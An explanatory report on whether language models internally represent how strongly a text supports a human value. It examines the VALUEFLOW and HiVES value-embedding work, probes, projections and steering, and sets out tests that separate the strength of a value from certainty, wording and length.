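# Do language models represent how strongly a value applies? Hierarchical value embeddings and the evidence for intensity

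## What value strength means for text and for models

Value strength, or intensity, is how strongly a text supports or opposes a human value. Researchers who study values in human writing, and more recently in the output of language models, have mostly worked with labels. The label "benevolence" fits equally well for sentences about a woman holding a door for her neighbour, donating her savings, or swimming out to rescue a stranger. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier methods, which rely on word lists or coarse ratings, because they tend to detect a value but miss its strength.

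Recent work tries to measure how strongly a text expresses a value by scoring texts for strength and by placing them in mathematical spaces based on theories of value. Whether a language model itself represents this strength while it reads or writes is a separate, harder question.

### Values, circles and trees

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz defined basic values in 1992 as goals that hold across situations, differ in importance and guide the life of a person or group. He named ten: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. He arranged them in a circle, where the same action can serve neighbouring values but values on opposite sides tend to conflict. For example, defying authority suits both self-direction and stimulation but conflicts with conformity.

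*Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) divides the same circle into nineteen narrower values and tests the division on 6,059 people in ten countries. Benevolence, for instance, is split into caring and dependability. The answers supported the nineteen distinctions and, for the most part, the predicted order. Schwartz has always treated the circle as a continuum, so the boundaries between values are partly a matter of convenience. The values need not be evenly spaced around the circle, and those directly opposite each other on the diagram are not always the ones that conflict most.

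The boundaries between values are soft. Schwartz limits benevolence to the welfare of people one is close to, so the swimmer who rescues a stranger is a better example of universalism–concern, the commitment to justice and protection for everyone. Her act is still benevolent in the everyday sense, which is enough for illustration. But when someone orders examples of a value from weak to strong, the stronger examples may start to express a neighboring value instead.

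A value hierarchy is a tree in which broad values divide into narrower ones. In the tree that Kim and colleagues draw from Schwartz's theory, self-transcendence divides into benevolence, universalism and humility, and benevolence divides into caring and dependability. Schwartz's circle of values does not fit neatly into a tree because hedonism, humility and face (the wish to protect one's public image) lie on borders between the broad groups, so the tree lists each of them under two parents. Depth in the tree does not indicate strength. Caring is narrower than benevolence but not weaker. Psychologists also use "value hierarchy" to mean a ranking of values by importance.

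Kim and colleagues use three other schemes besides Schwartz's. Moral Foundations Theory traces moral judgement to a few evolved concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, with liberty added later. Graham, Haidt and colleagues describe it at length in *Moral Foundations Theory* (2013). W. D. Ross held that several duties always carry some moral weight, but none always overrides the others. 1000-Word Philosophy's *W.D. Ross’s Ethics of “Prima Facie” Duties* (2023) lists seven, including keeping promises, making amends and not harming others, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) counts only five as basic. Karel Vasak's 1977 scheme divides human rights into three generations: civil and political rights; economic, social and cultural rights; and collective rights, such as the right to peace. Jensen argues in *Putting to rest the Three Generations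 Theory of human rights* that this division has no solid historical or analytic basis.

### Four meanings of "strongly"

Saying that a value applies strongly can mean at least four things, and it is not always clear which one a published score measures.

The strength of a value can mean its relevance, or whether it bears on the situation at all. In *Value Kaleidoscope*, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) trained a model called Kaleido to judge relevance separately from stance, which is whether a value counts for or against an act. In their example, someone tells a lie to protect a friend's feelings. Honesty is relevant and counts against the lie, the friend's well-being is relevant and counts in favor of it, and economic well-being is irrelevant. A highly relevant value can therefore count either for or against an act. Benevolence is as relevant to a man who watches a stranger drown as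 to a woman who swims out to help, but the two acts are at opposite ends of any scale of support for benevolence.

Strength, as defined at the start, is the degree of that support or opposition. Kaleido's labels only mark an act as supported, opposed or dependent on context, so they do not record strength. Kim and colleagues record it by scoring each text on each value from −10 to +10, where the sign gives the stance and the size gives the strength. On such a scale, donating savings should score higher than holding a door. Scores can be compared only within one value. The procedure cannot establish that a text scoring 8 for benevolence expresses benevolence as strongly as a text scoring 8 for security expresses security.

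Importance is a property of a person, or of a model that answers as if it were one. Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, measured it in six language models with a questionnaire that psychologists use on people. Each of its 57 items describes somebody and what matters to them, and the respondent marks from 1 to 6 how similar that person is to them. Three items cover each of the nineteen values. The score for a value is the mean of its three answers minus the respondent's mean over the whole questionnaire, so it measures the value's priority relative to the others rather than how high the respondent's marks are overall. Someone who marks the caring items 5 and averages 5 overall scores 0 for caring. Someone who marks them 4 and averages 3 overall scores +1, so by this measure caring matters more to the second person, despite the lower marks.

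The importance a person places on a value can differ from how strongly their actions or writing express it. A person who puts benevolence above everything may do no more than hold a door, and a copywriter with no interest in charity can write a stirring appeal for donations. The Schwartz circle is based on importance, because it summarises which values the same people tend to rate alike. When a model's questionnaire answers reproduce the circle, they therefore provide evidence about how values relate to one another, but not about how strongly a particular text expresses them.

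The remaining meaning is confidence, or how confident a classifier is that the value is present. "She held the door for her neighbour" is a weak but unmistakable case, so a good classifier should be highly confident. "He gave his savings to his brother the week before the bankruptcy hearing" may describe a far larger sacrifice, but a good classifier should be less confident because he may have been hiding the money from creditors.

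Confidence is easy to mistake for strength because both can be expressed as numbers. Kaleido produces a relevance score, which the larger system around it uses to filter out unsuitable values. But Sorensen and colleagues trained Kaleido to judge relevance from yes-or-no examples, in which values that GPT-4 had proposed for a situation counted as relevant and values taken from other situations counted as irrelevant. This training doesn't reward a higher score when more is at stake. Votes have the same weakness. When Kim and colleagues label the stance of a text, seven language models each classify it as supporting the value, opposing it or unrelated to it, and the median becomes the label. A unanimous vote that holding the door is generous would show that the models agree, but not how generous the act is.

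### Vectors and what their length might hold

Models process text as vectors, which are long lists of numbers that can be pictured as arrows. An embedding is the vector that a trained model assigns to a text so that similar texts lie close together. Activations are the vectors that a language model computes at each layer as it predicts the next word. They matter most for studying what a model represents, because its output depends on them.

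Every vector has a direction and a length, and the length is its norm. To compare two texts, researchers usually take the cosine similarity of their vectors, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖a‖ is the norm, or length, of a. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Dividing by the norms removes any effect of length. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model assigns the vector (1, 1) to the held door and (3, 3) to the rescue. The norms are about 1.4 and 4.2, but the cosine similarity is 1. If the model represents strength by length, cosine similarity does not capture the difference in strength.

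Many embedding methods rescale every vector to length one. Both sentences in the example then have the vector (0.71, 0.71), and the difference between them is lost. Kim and colleagues rescale their vectors this way. Their embedding could still represent strength, since stronger texts could point more directly towards a value than weaker ones do. But strength would have to lie in the angle, because every vector has the same length.

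Kim and colleagues use "direction" for what this report calls stance, a label of +1 for a text that supports a value and −1 for a text that opposes it. To avoid confusion, this report uses "direction" only for where a vector points. A text that opposes benevolence has that stance because of what it means, before any model turns it into a vector.

A value vector is a direction that separates texts expressing a value from texts that do not. Researchers usually compute it by averaging the vectors in each group and taking the difference between the two averages. Kim and colleagues do this in the embedding space with supporting and opposing texts, and the same method works on activations. Projection is how far an activation extends along the value vector. If the value vector in the invented example is (1, 0), the held door has a projection of 1 and the rescue a projection of 3, which makes projection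 the natural candidate for an internal measure of strength.

The projection is only a candidate measure of strength. The method uses group labels without degrees, so the door and rescue examples count equally in the same average. If the projection is still higher for the rescue than for the door, the difference might reflect strength, but it might also reflect greater confidence, more emotional wording or a longer sentence. Distinguishing these explanations requires tests designed for that purpose.

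### What a score allows one to say

The strength scores usually come from a judge model, a language model that researchers ask to rate or rank texts written by people or by other models. The conclusions that researchers can draw from these scores depend on the type of scale. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, distinguished ordinal scales, such as mineral hardness, which give only an order, from interval scales, such as degrees Celsius, on which equal differences in the numbers represent equal differences in the quantity measured. Averages of ordinal scores are inaccurate to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal.

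A judge that ranks the rescue above the savings and the savings above the door has given only an order. Claiming that the step from door to savings is as large as the step from savings to rescue, or that a prompt raised a model's benevolence by three points on average, requires something closer to an interval scale. Signed scores also need a meaningful zero. Stevens noted that the zero of an interval scale is a convention, and that psychologists seldom have to worry about it because traits such as intelligence are always present to some positive degree. But support for a value can turn into opposition, so a misplaced zero would make mild support look like mild opposition.

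### Strength in the text, strength in the model

Even if a judge produces reliable, evenly spaced scores for thousands of texts, those scores describe only the texts. The model that wrote them need not contain any quantity that rises and falls with the score. The judge may not contain such a quantity either, since it can make each comparison separately without assigning a strength to either text on its own.

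Kim and colleagues' formal definition of steerability measures value strength in a model's text, not in its activations. A user gives a model M a query x and a list of values aᵢ with target strengths λᵢ, and the model returns a response y. The model counts as steerable if I(y | x, aᵢ) ≈ λᵢ for every value on the list, where I is the function that scores responses. Because I takes only the response, the query and the value as inputs, two models that wrote the same replies would both pass or both fail, even if their internal workings were quite different. This is a reasonable definition for someone who wants a chatbot to sound slightly or very benevolent on request, but it cannot settle whether the model represents how benevolent it is being. To settle that, researchers have to measure the activations, and preferably change them and see whether the strength of the value in the reply changes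 too.

VALUEFLOW is the most ambitious attempt so far to measure and control value strength. Kim and colleagues describe its three parts as independently usable. HiVES is an embedding model trained to respect value hierarchies. VIDB is a database of texts with strength scores, with about 10,000 texts for each value. It comes with an evaluator that scores a new response by having a judge model rank it against texts from the database. The steering experiments ask ten language models to express 32 values, drawn from all four theories, at set strengths. On their project page, Kim and colleagues pair each part with a question: which value, how strongly, and how controllable. The answers rest on different evidence. The rankings that produce the strength scores don't use HiVES, and the main steering experiments vary the prompt and score the reply without examining what happens inside the model.

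## What would show that a representation carries strength

Projection onto a value vector measures strength only if the model builds its activations in a particular way. Researchers who look for concepts inside language models often assume it does. This assumption has two parts, and evidence for the first doesn't automatically support the second.

### An activation as a sum of features

A feature is anything about an input that a model registers, such as that the text is in French or that someone in it is being kind. The usual picture writes the activation h at one layer as a weighted sum of vectors, one for each feature:

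h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ

Here wᵢ is a unit vector in the direction for feature i, and the coefficient xᵢ is the amount of that feature in the sum. For any text, most coefficients are close to zero. For "She held the door for her neighbour", the coefficient might be small for benevolence and larger for doors.

The first part of the assumption is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that features correspond to directions. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah defines a representation as linear if the vectors of different features add together and a more intense feature has the same vector multiplied by a larger number. All the levels of one feature then lie on a ray that starts at zero. Olah was not confident that this definition would last.

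The second part is that the coefficient grows with degree, so a more benevolent act gets more of the benevolence vector. Writers often assume this in the definition. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) describes the magnitude of a feature as encoding its "impact", and the online notes *Collection of some mech interp knowledge about transformers* describe it as corresponding to the "strength or importance" of a concept. But a feature could have a large impact on the next word without being present to a high degree.

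In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) expect the magnitude of the coefficient on a direction to correlate with the degree of the property in the scene when that property is gradable, such as weight, loudness or redness. But they warn against always reading magnitude as degree. Nothing can be more or less the Golden Gate Bridge, so a large coefficient on a "Golden Gate Bridge" direction must instead reflect how much evidence the input gives for the bridge, or how salient it makes the bridge for predicting the next word.

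Acts can be more or less benevolent, so a coefficient for benevolence could measure how benevolent an act is. But it could also measure how salient benevolence is in the text. An encyclopaedia entry on the history of charity is about benevolence throughout, while "She gave a stranger one of her kidneys" describes a very benevolent act without mentioning benevolence. If the coefficient follows salience, the encyclopaedia entry may get the larger one.

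Even a coefficient that follows degree may be hard to read off. Projecting h onto the value vector gives the value's coefficient plus a contribution from every other feature whose vector is not at right angles to it. Models probably store more features than they have dimensions, as Beckmann and Queloz explain, so some overlap is unavoidable. If a topic vector has a cosine of 0.2 with the benevolence vector, a topic coefficient of 5 adds 1 to the projection, which could be as much as the held door adds. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) therefore distinguishes linear representation from linear accessibility, which is whether a linear readout can recover the features.

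The hypothesis also fails for some features. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle, and the numbers in two-digit sums, which lie on a spiral. Results also depend on how researchers define the feature. In a model trained on the board game Othello, linear classifiers distinguished white discs from black ones with only 62–75% accuracy, but distinguished "my" discs from "yours" with 99%. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linear representation is testable only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset. The claim should also specify whether the model only forms the representation or uses it to produce its output. A claim about value strength should meet the same requirements.

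### What rescaling to length one removes

The previous section used invented vectors, (1, 1) for the held door and (3, 3) for the rescue. Suppose the first axis stands for benevolence and the second for a topic, physical action. A third text, also invented, is about a woman who donates her savings, and its vector is (3, 1). The donation is then as benevolent as the rescue but involves little physical action.

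As before, rescaling makes the door and the rescue identical, at (0.71, 0.71). The donation becomes (0.95, 0.32) and remains different from them because it points more directly along the value axis. Its cosine with that axis is 0.95, compared with 0.71 for the other two.

So strength can survive in the angle, but in an altered form. If v is the value coefficient and t the topic coefficient, the cosine with the value axis is

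v / √(v² + t²)

With t fixed at 1, the cosine is 0.71, 0.89, 0.95 and 0.97 as v goes from 1 to 4. The order is preserved, but the steps shrink quickly. If t varies, the order can change too. A text at (1, 0.2), which is mildly benevolent and about little else, has a cosine of 0.98 and ranks above the donation. The angle measures the value's share of the text's content, which matches strength only when the rest of the content stays about the same. Training could still make the angle follow strength in an embedding model such as HiVES.

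Language models similarly rescale their own activations. Before an activation enters each attention or feed-forward layer, layer normalization brings it to a standard scale, so doubling the entire vector leaves that layer's input unchanged. This makes the overall norm a poor candidate for strength. A single feature's coefficient is more promising, because tripling it barely changes the norm when thousands of other features also contribute, so most of the increase remains after rescaling.

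### Certainty and strength in a yes/no probe

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. *Probing the Probes* (2025) describes the common kind, which learns from examples where a concept is present or absent. The probe computes a score s = w · h + b from an activation h, with learned weights w and a constant b, and turns the score into a probability p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). Training raises s for every example labelled "present" and lowers it for every example labelled "absent".

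Suppose a probe for benevolence produces these invented scores, and readers who know the whole story have rated each act's benevolence from 0 to 10.

| Text | Rated strength | Probe score s | Probability p |
|---|---|---|---|
| She kindly held the door for her neighbour. | 2 | 4.0 | 0.98 |
| She gave a stranger one of her kidneys. | 9 | 4.0 | 0.98 |
| He paid off his rival's debts and told no one. | 7 | 0.4 | 0.60 |

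The probe works as trained, but its scores reflect how certain it is that the value applies, rather than how strongly it applies. The word "kindly" makes the door case clear, while the man who pays his rival's debts might want power over him. The door and the kidney therefore get the same score, and the debts come last, although readers rate them far above the door. Training would not correct this, because the door and the kidney have the same label.

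Other researchers use this same number as a measure of confidence. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) clips a linear probe's output to between 0 and 1 and uses the result as a judge model's confidence. *From Seeds to Semantics* (2026), which studies image generators, uses the absolute value of a yes/no classifier's score, because an image that scores near zero is close to the decision boundary, where its label is least certain.

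The usual way to compute a value vector is to subtract one group's average from another's, which avoids the probability formula but keeps the yes/no labels. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) prefers these difference vectors because they are more causally implicated in a model's output than the directions that logistic regression finds. That is a reason to use them in experiments, but not evidence that they represent degree. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) acknowledge that plausibility is a matter of degree, but treat it as true or false to compare it with logical validity. Their plausibility vector may represent degree, but they don't test whether it does.

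In ordinary text, strong cases also tend to be clear ones, so a projection that carries only certainty will still correlate with strength. Researchers therefore need texts like the door and the debts, where strength and certainty diverge. They can also hold certainty fixed. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) runs a comparable check for emotions. It computes eight emotion vectors from 7,417 labelled comments and tests whether projections onto them add information beyond the model's own output margin for sentiment. For values, researchers could test whether projection still predicts rated strength among texts that a probe classifies with equal confidence.

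### Order

Five tests, listed from least to most demanding, can support a claim that a representation carries strength. The first is whether projection rises with strength as rated by independent judges. Ratings from the model under study wouldn't be independent, because they could share its errors.

The test also has to compare texts within one stance. A projection could perfectly separate texts that support benevolence from texts that oppose it, but order the texts within each group at random. If the two groups were the same size, the projection's rank correlation with the strength scores would still be about 0.75, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. A correlation over the full range from −10 to +10 can therefore be high even when the model represents only stance.

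The same problem arises in work on emotion. *Emo-H2A* (2026), a project that drives a robot's face from a language model's internal states, derives axes for valence (unpleasant to pleasant), arousal and dominance. On 300 words not used to construct the axes, the average rank correlations with human ratings ranged from 0.68 to 0.78 across six models. That is good evidence that the axes separate their two ends. But if the words are spread over both halves of each scale, telling the ends apart could account for most of the correlation. A test of strength would use the correlation among pleasant words only.

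If projection and rated strength are unrelated among supporting texts, the claim fails for that model, layer, value and dataset. The only exception is when the ratings are unreliable, because no projection can match an order that the raters disagree on.

### Spacing

A projection can rank items correctly even if the same distance along it stands for different amounts at different points. Numbers are the best-studied case. AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, found that several models keep numbers in order along a line but squeeze the larger ones together. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, preregistered his predictions and measured distances between activations for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, and for durations and physical distances. A logarithmic scale, on which equal ratios take up equal space, fitted better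 than an evenly spaced one in all 96 combinations of model, kind of quantity and layer. Where the fit for numbers was best in one model, the logarithmic scale explained 83–88% of the variation in distances and the even scale explained 14–32%.

Cacioli also explains why other researchers who used linear probes concluded that the scale was evenly spaced. A logarithmic curve is nearly straight over a short range, so a linear probe can recover values along it well without revealing its overall shape. A study of value strength that covers only mild texts could lead to the same mistake.

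Uneven spacing would show that one unit of projection doesn't mean the same thing everywhere, so we couldn't say that one text is twice as far along as another. It wouldn't refute the claim about order. The comparison also requires the judge's scale to have even steps. If the step from 2 to 4 on that scale is larger than the step from 7 to 9, an even projection will look uneven. Researchers could avoid this problem by asking people to compare gaps directly, for instance whether the gap between the held door and the donation is larger than the gap between the donation and the kidney.

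### Controls for length, topic and wording

Strong texts differ from weak ones in many ways besides strength. A description of a water rescue is longer than a description of someone holding a door, and it mentions danger and water. The writer is also more likely to use words like "desperately" or "truly". Any of these differences could raise the projection.

AlQuabeh and colleagues tested whether text length could explain the apparent ordering of numbers by size. Larger numbers take up more tokens, the units into which a model splits text, so the team repeated the analysis with random strings of letters of matching lengths. In Llama 2 7B, the rank correlation fell from 0.97 for numbers to 0.45 for letters, but in Pythia 2.8B and Mistral 7B, the correlation for letters was still 0.89. In those two models, most of the apparent ordering could come from length.

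A better approach is to hold the wording nearly constant. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 messages in which a user reports taking a given number of milligrams of Tylenol for back pain. Only the number changed, from a safe dose to a dangerous one, and the projections onto emotion vectors changed with it. Length and vocabulary are unlikely to explain this, but a general response to large numbers might. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), which trains probes to detect planted errors, reports a similar weakness: its clean and corrupted texts address the same problem but differ in digits, units and length.

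With values, a pair of sentences can separate strength from the size of a number. A larger X means a greater sacrifice in "She had £1,000 and gave away £X" but a smaller one in "She had £X and gave away £500". A projection that tracks benevolence should rise with X in the first sentence and fall in the second, while one that tracks the size of the number would rise in both. A similar test for adverbs would compare a small favour described in gushing prose ("she so very kindly held the door") with a large one described flatly.

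Statistical cleaning can supplement these designs. Sofroniew and colleagues ran emotionally neutral texts through the model, found the main directions along which its activations varied, and removed them from the emotion vectors. This can remove patterns that occur in neutral text, but not danger or urgency, which neutral text mostly lacks.

If the projection changes with the adverbs when the deed stays the same, but doesn't change with the deed when the wording stays the same, it was measuring style. Even a projection that measures strength should change somewhat with wording, because part of what an adverb adds is strength. "I care deeply about my neighbours" does express more benevolence than "I care about my neighbours". The test is whether the projection still changes with the deed once the adverbs are matched.

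### Transfer to new texts, values and languages

A vector may also work only on texts like those used to compute it. Lee and colleagues recall that GloVe, a set of word embeddings, solved 75% of analogies of the form "a is to b as c is to what?" on a standard test, but under 30% on a larger one that covered more kinds of relation. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* tests for this problem by leaving out one type of error during training and then checking whether the probe detects it. A similar test for benevolence would compute the vector from stories about money and test it on stories about time, risk or forgiveness.

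Translation is a harder test because it changes nearly every surface cue at once. *Emo-H2A* builds its emotion axes from English words and then projects words from five languages, including Chinese, onto them. For value strength, Chinese texts about benevolence would have to fall in the right order from weak to strong, not just on the correct side of the axis.

The method should carry over to other values, so a security vector built the same way should order texts about security by how strongly that value applies. The benevolence vector itself should not order them this way, because if it did, it would probably be a vector for intensity in general, or for drama. Vectors for related concepts can overlap a good deal. Bertolazzi and colleagues found average cosines of 0.53 to 0.64 between the vectors for validity and plausibility, compared with 0.10 to 0.13 between validity and an unrelated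 word-category task. Moving activations along the plausibility vector also changed the models' judgments of validity.

A failure on new texts or languages refutes the claim that the model has a general representation of how strongly the value applies, but the model may still represent strength within one kind of text.

### Causal use

The remaining test is to change the coefficient and see whether the model's output changes in strength by a predictable amount. A representation can pass all the earlier tests and still fail this one. While models compared two numbers, Cacioli pushed their activations along the direction for magnitude and, as a control, along ten random directions. In early layers, where the logarithmic pattern was weakest, the magnitude direction had 4.1 times the effect of the random ones. In later layers, where the pattern was clearest, the ratio was only 1.2, so anyone who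 chose a layer by how neatly it arranged the examples would have picked one where the magnitude direction had little more effect than a random one. The models also had the same orderly geometry for durations and physical distances, but compared these quantities no better than chance.

A vector for the strength of benevolence should make a reply slightly more benevolent when researchers add a little of it and much more benevolent when they add a lot. Changing a yes/no answer is also not enough to show this. Bertolazzi and colleagues measure a vector's power by the share of verdicts that flip when they add or subtract it. In late layers nearly all do, which shows that the vector controls the verdict.

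Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, tested for this kind of gradation with facts. They looked for directions in a model's activations that predict the numbers it gives, then added varying amounts of those directions. Llama 2 13B normally answers that the philosopher Karl Popper was born in 1902. Moving its activations further along one direction changed the answer to 1929, then 1932, then 1941.

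In their other example, the unedited model gives the population of the German town of Zittau as 40,000. An edit at a fifth of full strength raises the answer to 1.3 billion, and edits at half strength or more raise it to 7.5 billion. A full-strength edit in the other direction lowers it only to 12,000. The rank correlation between edit and answer is 0.98, so the answers are in almost perfect order, but the amount they change does not match the strength of the edit. The two large figures are close to the populations of China and of the world, which suggests that the edit moved the model from one familiar number to another instead of gradually along a scale.

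For values, an effect could count as "predictable" if researchers can estimate it on one set of prompts and use that estimate to forecast it on another. If adding one unit of the benevolence vector raises judged strength by two points on the first set, it should raise it by about two points on the second, unless the rating reaches the top of the scale. Researchers can't establish this by testing only one amount of a vector. Sofroniew and colleagues added 35 emotion vectors, each at the same relative strength, while Claude chose between activities. The vectors whose projections best predicted Claude's preferences also shifted those preferences most. This is good evidence of causal influence, but the experiment didn't test different amounts of the same vector.

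The output needs human raters as well as automatic ones. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026), people rated the emotions in texts from a steered model. Steering raised the target emotion but also related unpleasant ones, and surprise barely changed. An automatic rater missed this spillover, scoring the other emotions as steady or lower. If a benevolence vector also made replies more emotional, an automatic rater could miss that too.

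If adding the vector changes the output no more than adding a random vector of equal length, strength may still be readable from that layer, but the experiment gives no evidence that the model uses it. If the output changes in the right order but by erratic amounts, as with Zittau, the result supports a causal influence but not a usable scale. Some steering experiments on values vary how much of the vector they add, and "Reading and changing value strength in activations" discusses them.

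## Embeddings trained on value hierarchies

Kim and colleagues built HiVES by further training an existing embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, so that texts with nearby labels in a value hierarchy got similar vectors. Whether HiVES could represent how strongly a value applies depends on the labels and the loss, the quantity that training reduces.

### How the texts get their labels

The training texts come from six public collections that contain about 120,000 distinct texts, nearly half of them from Social Chemistry. Most of the texts are short. For example, one ValueNet text about a boy who wants to impress his parents at baseball is labeled as support for achievement.

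The collections use different label schemes, so Kim and colleagues place every text in the tree for its theory. Schwartz's tree has three levels, the moral-foundations tree has two, the rights tree has three, and Ross's seven duties form a single level. A text starts at the top, and seven language models each vote for one branch. A branch wins if it gets at least five votes or leads by at least two. The five-vote rule is redundant, since five votes out of seven always give a lead of at least three. The two-vote lead is a fairly loose standard, since in the moral-foundations tree, which has six branches at the top, three votes are enough if the other four go to four different foundations.

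If no branch wins, the models vote again with "neutral" as an extra option. If a majority chooses neutral, the process ends for that text. People who can see the vote counts settle any remaining cases. Once a branch is chosen, the text moves down to it and the vote repeats. The final label is the whole path, such as self-transcendence, benevolence, caring.

With this procedure, a mistake near the top rules out the correct label further down. If the panel chose correctly 90% of the time at each of three levels, it would get 73% of full paths right. *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?* (2026) found a similar problem in classifiers. The classifiers could learn Schwartz's broad groups from single sentences, but choosing the broad group first and the narrow value second often lowered accuracy. Errors compounded, and the first step discarded correct values.

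The stance label is the median of the seven models' votes. If the votes are widely spread, the models vote again one level up in the value hierarchy, and Kim and colleagues drop the text if its stance is still unclear. This may remove many texts from the middle of the strength scale, between support and opposition.

The finished label consists of a path and a sign. "She held the door for her neighbour" and "She gave her neighbour one of her kidneys" would both be labelled as supporting caring, and the label would not record the difference between them.

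### Stage 1: pulling labels together

The first stage uses a contrastive loss, which compares each text with the others in a small batch and rewards the model for putting texts with matching labels closest together. Let zᵢ be the vector for text i, rescaled to length one. The similarity of two texts is

sᵢⱼ = (zᵢ · zⱼ) / τ

where τ, the temperature, is a small number that magnifies differences. For each level v of the tree, the "positives" for text i are the other texts with the same path down to that level and the same stance. The loss for text i and one positive j is

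−log [ exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₐ exp(sᵢₐ) ]

where the sum runs over every text in the batch except i. The fraction is j's share of the total, so the loss is small when j is much more similar to i than the rest of the batch is. Averaging over all positives and all texts gives the loss for the level, L_v, and averaging over the levels gives L_hier.

Suppose a batch contains three other texts whose cosines with text i are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and τ is 0.1. Their shares are about 95%, 5% and 0.2%. If the only positive is the text at 0.8, the loss is 0.05 and training changes little. If it is the text at 0.5, the loss is 3.05, and training moves that text closer to text i and pushes the other two away.

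The levels make the space hierarchical because the more of the path two texts share, the more terms in the loss pull them together. For a text that supports caring, another text that supports caring is a positive at all three levels. A text that supports dependability, the other branch of benevolence, is a positive at two levels, and one that supports universalism is a positive at one. Texts that oppose caring are never positives for texts that support it.

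Values with two parents fit this scheme badly. If the panel assigns one text about hedonism to openness to change and another to self-enhancement, their paths differ from the first level, so under the published definition the loss treats the two texts as unrelated.

Stage 1 runs for 450,000 steps with 64 texts in a batch, enough to go through the whole collection about 240 times.

### Stage 2: linking the four theories

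Stage 1 works within each theory, so it does not bring Schwartz's benevolence close to Ross's duty of beneficence. To connect the theories, Kim and colleagues build 274 concept anchors, short sentences that describe situations found across theories. They also use "anchor" for a separate set of reference texts with known strength scores. To build the concept anchors, they group all the texts into about 500 clusters with a larger embedding model, and GPT-4.1 summarises the most central texts in each cluster in one neutral sentence. They then remove small clusters and merge near-duplicates. They also write 407 plain-language phrases, such as "Animal well-being" and "Duty to obey traffic laws", as further anchors.

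Each text is matched to an anchor, and the loss has the same form as before:

−log [ exp(zᵢ · v₊ / τ) / Σₖ exp(zᵢ · vₖ / τ) ]

Here v₊ is the vector of the matching anchor and the sum runs over all the anchors in the set. Kim and colleagues compute this loss for two sets, individual anchors and theory-level anchors, and add both to the hierarchical loss:

L = L_hier + 0.5 L_ind + 1.0 L_theory

This stage takes 50,000 steps at a tenth of the earlier learning rate.

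The anchors group texts by situation, and the same situation can involve very different degrees of a value. The cluster for the anchor "Sacrificing someone to save others" includes a text about someone who gives their own life to save children from a burning church and another about someone who sacrifices teammates to win a game. These acts differ greatly in benevolence, but stage 2 pulls both texts towards the same anchor.

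### What the metrics reward

Kim and colleagues evaluate HiVES with three metrics. One of them, similarity correlation, compares the cosine similarity of two texts with a target called label affinity:

affinity = (number of tree levels with matching labels) + 0.5 if the stance matches

The table applies this formula to invented texts. Each row compares a text with "She held the door for her neighbour", which supports caring. The last column gives the number of levels at which the stage 1 loss treats the two texts as a positive pair.

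| Second text | Label | Affinity | Levels as a positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| She gave her neighbour one of her kidneys. | caring, supports | 3.5 | 3 |
| She let the door slam in her neighbour's face. | caring, opposes | 3.0 | 0 |
| He drove his friend to the airport, as he had promised. | dependability, supports | 2.5 | 2 |
| She campaigned to save a forest. | universalism–nature, supports | 1.5 | 1 |
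| He made his staff stand whenever he came in. | power–dominance, supports | 0.5 | 0 |

Holding a door and donating a kidney get an affinity of 3.5, the highest possible. Holding a door and holding a gate would get the same score. An embedding that placed the first pair some distance apart because donating a kidney is a much greater sacrifice would score lower.

The metric and the loss also treat stance differently. The slammed door has a higher affinity with the held door than the promised lift does. But during stage 1, the promised lift is a positive for the held door at two levels, and the slammed door is never one.

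Hierarchical ranking accuracy has the same quirk. For each text, Kim and colleagues take up to one comparison text from each of five tiers. From nearest to farthest, the tiers contain texts with the same path and stance, the same path but the opposite stance, a different leaf of the same value, a different value in the same broad group, and a different broad group. Five comparison texts form ten pairs, and a pair counts as correct if the text from the nearer tier has the higher cosine similarity to the original text.

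A model that recovered every path but ignored stance would get nine of these pairs right and guess on the tenth, scoring about 95%. A model that followed the stage 1 loss closely would rank the slammed door below the promised lift and the forest campaign, so it would get two pairs wrong and score 80%. A high score is therefore good evidence that an embedding separates values, but weak evidence that it separates support from opposition, a distinction that any signed measure of strength needs.

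The remaining metric, orthogonality, compares the value vectors that Kim and colleagues compute from supporting and opposing texts. The orthogonality of two vectors is 1 − |cos|, which is 1 when they are at right angles and 0 when they point in the same or opposite directions.

High orthogonality makes it easier to change one value without affecting another, but Schwartz's theory doesn't predict it. On his circle, neighbouring values should have similar vectors and conflicting values should have opposed ones. An embedding that reproduced the circle perfectly would score poorly on this metric, because twelve vectors spaced evenly around a flat circle have an average orthogonality of 0.41.

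### Results, and a baseline trained for something else

Kim and colleagues report that HiVES outperforms both the original Qwen3 model and UniVaR, another embedding model for values, by over 20% in ranking accuracy and over 50% in similarity correlation. They also report that its vectors for different values are closer to perpendicular, both for Schwartz's values and for the moral foundations. Related values still have somewhat similar vectors. Benevolence is near universalism, fairness is near justice and reciprocity, and the care foundation is near the duty of beneficence, which comes from a different theory.

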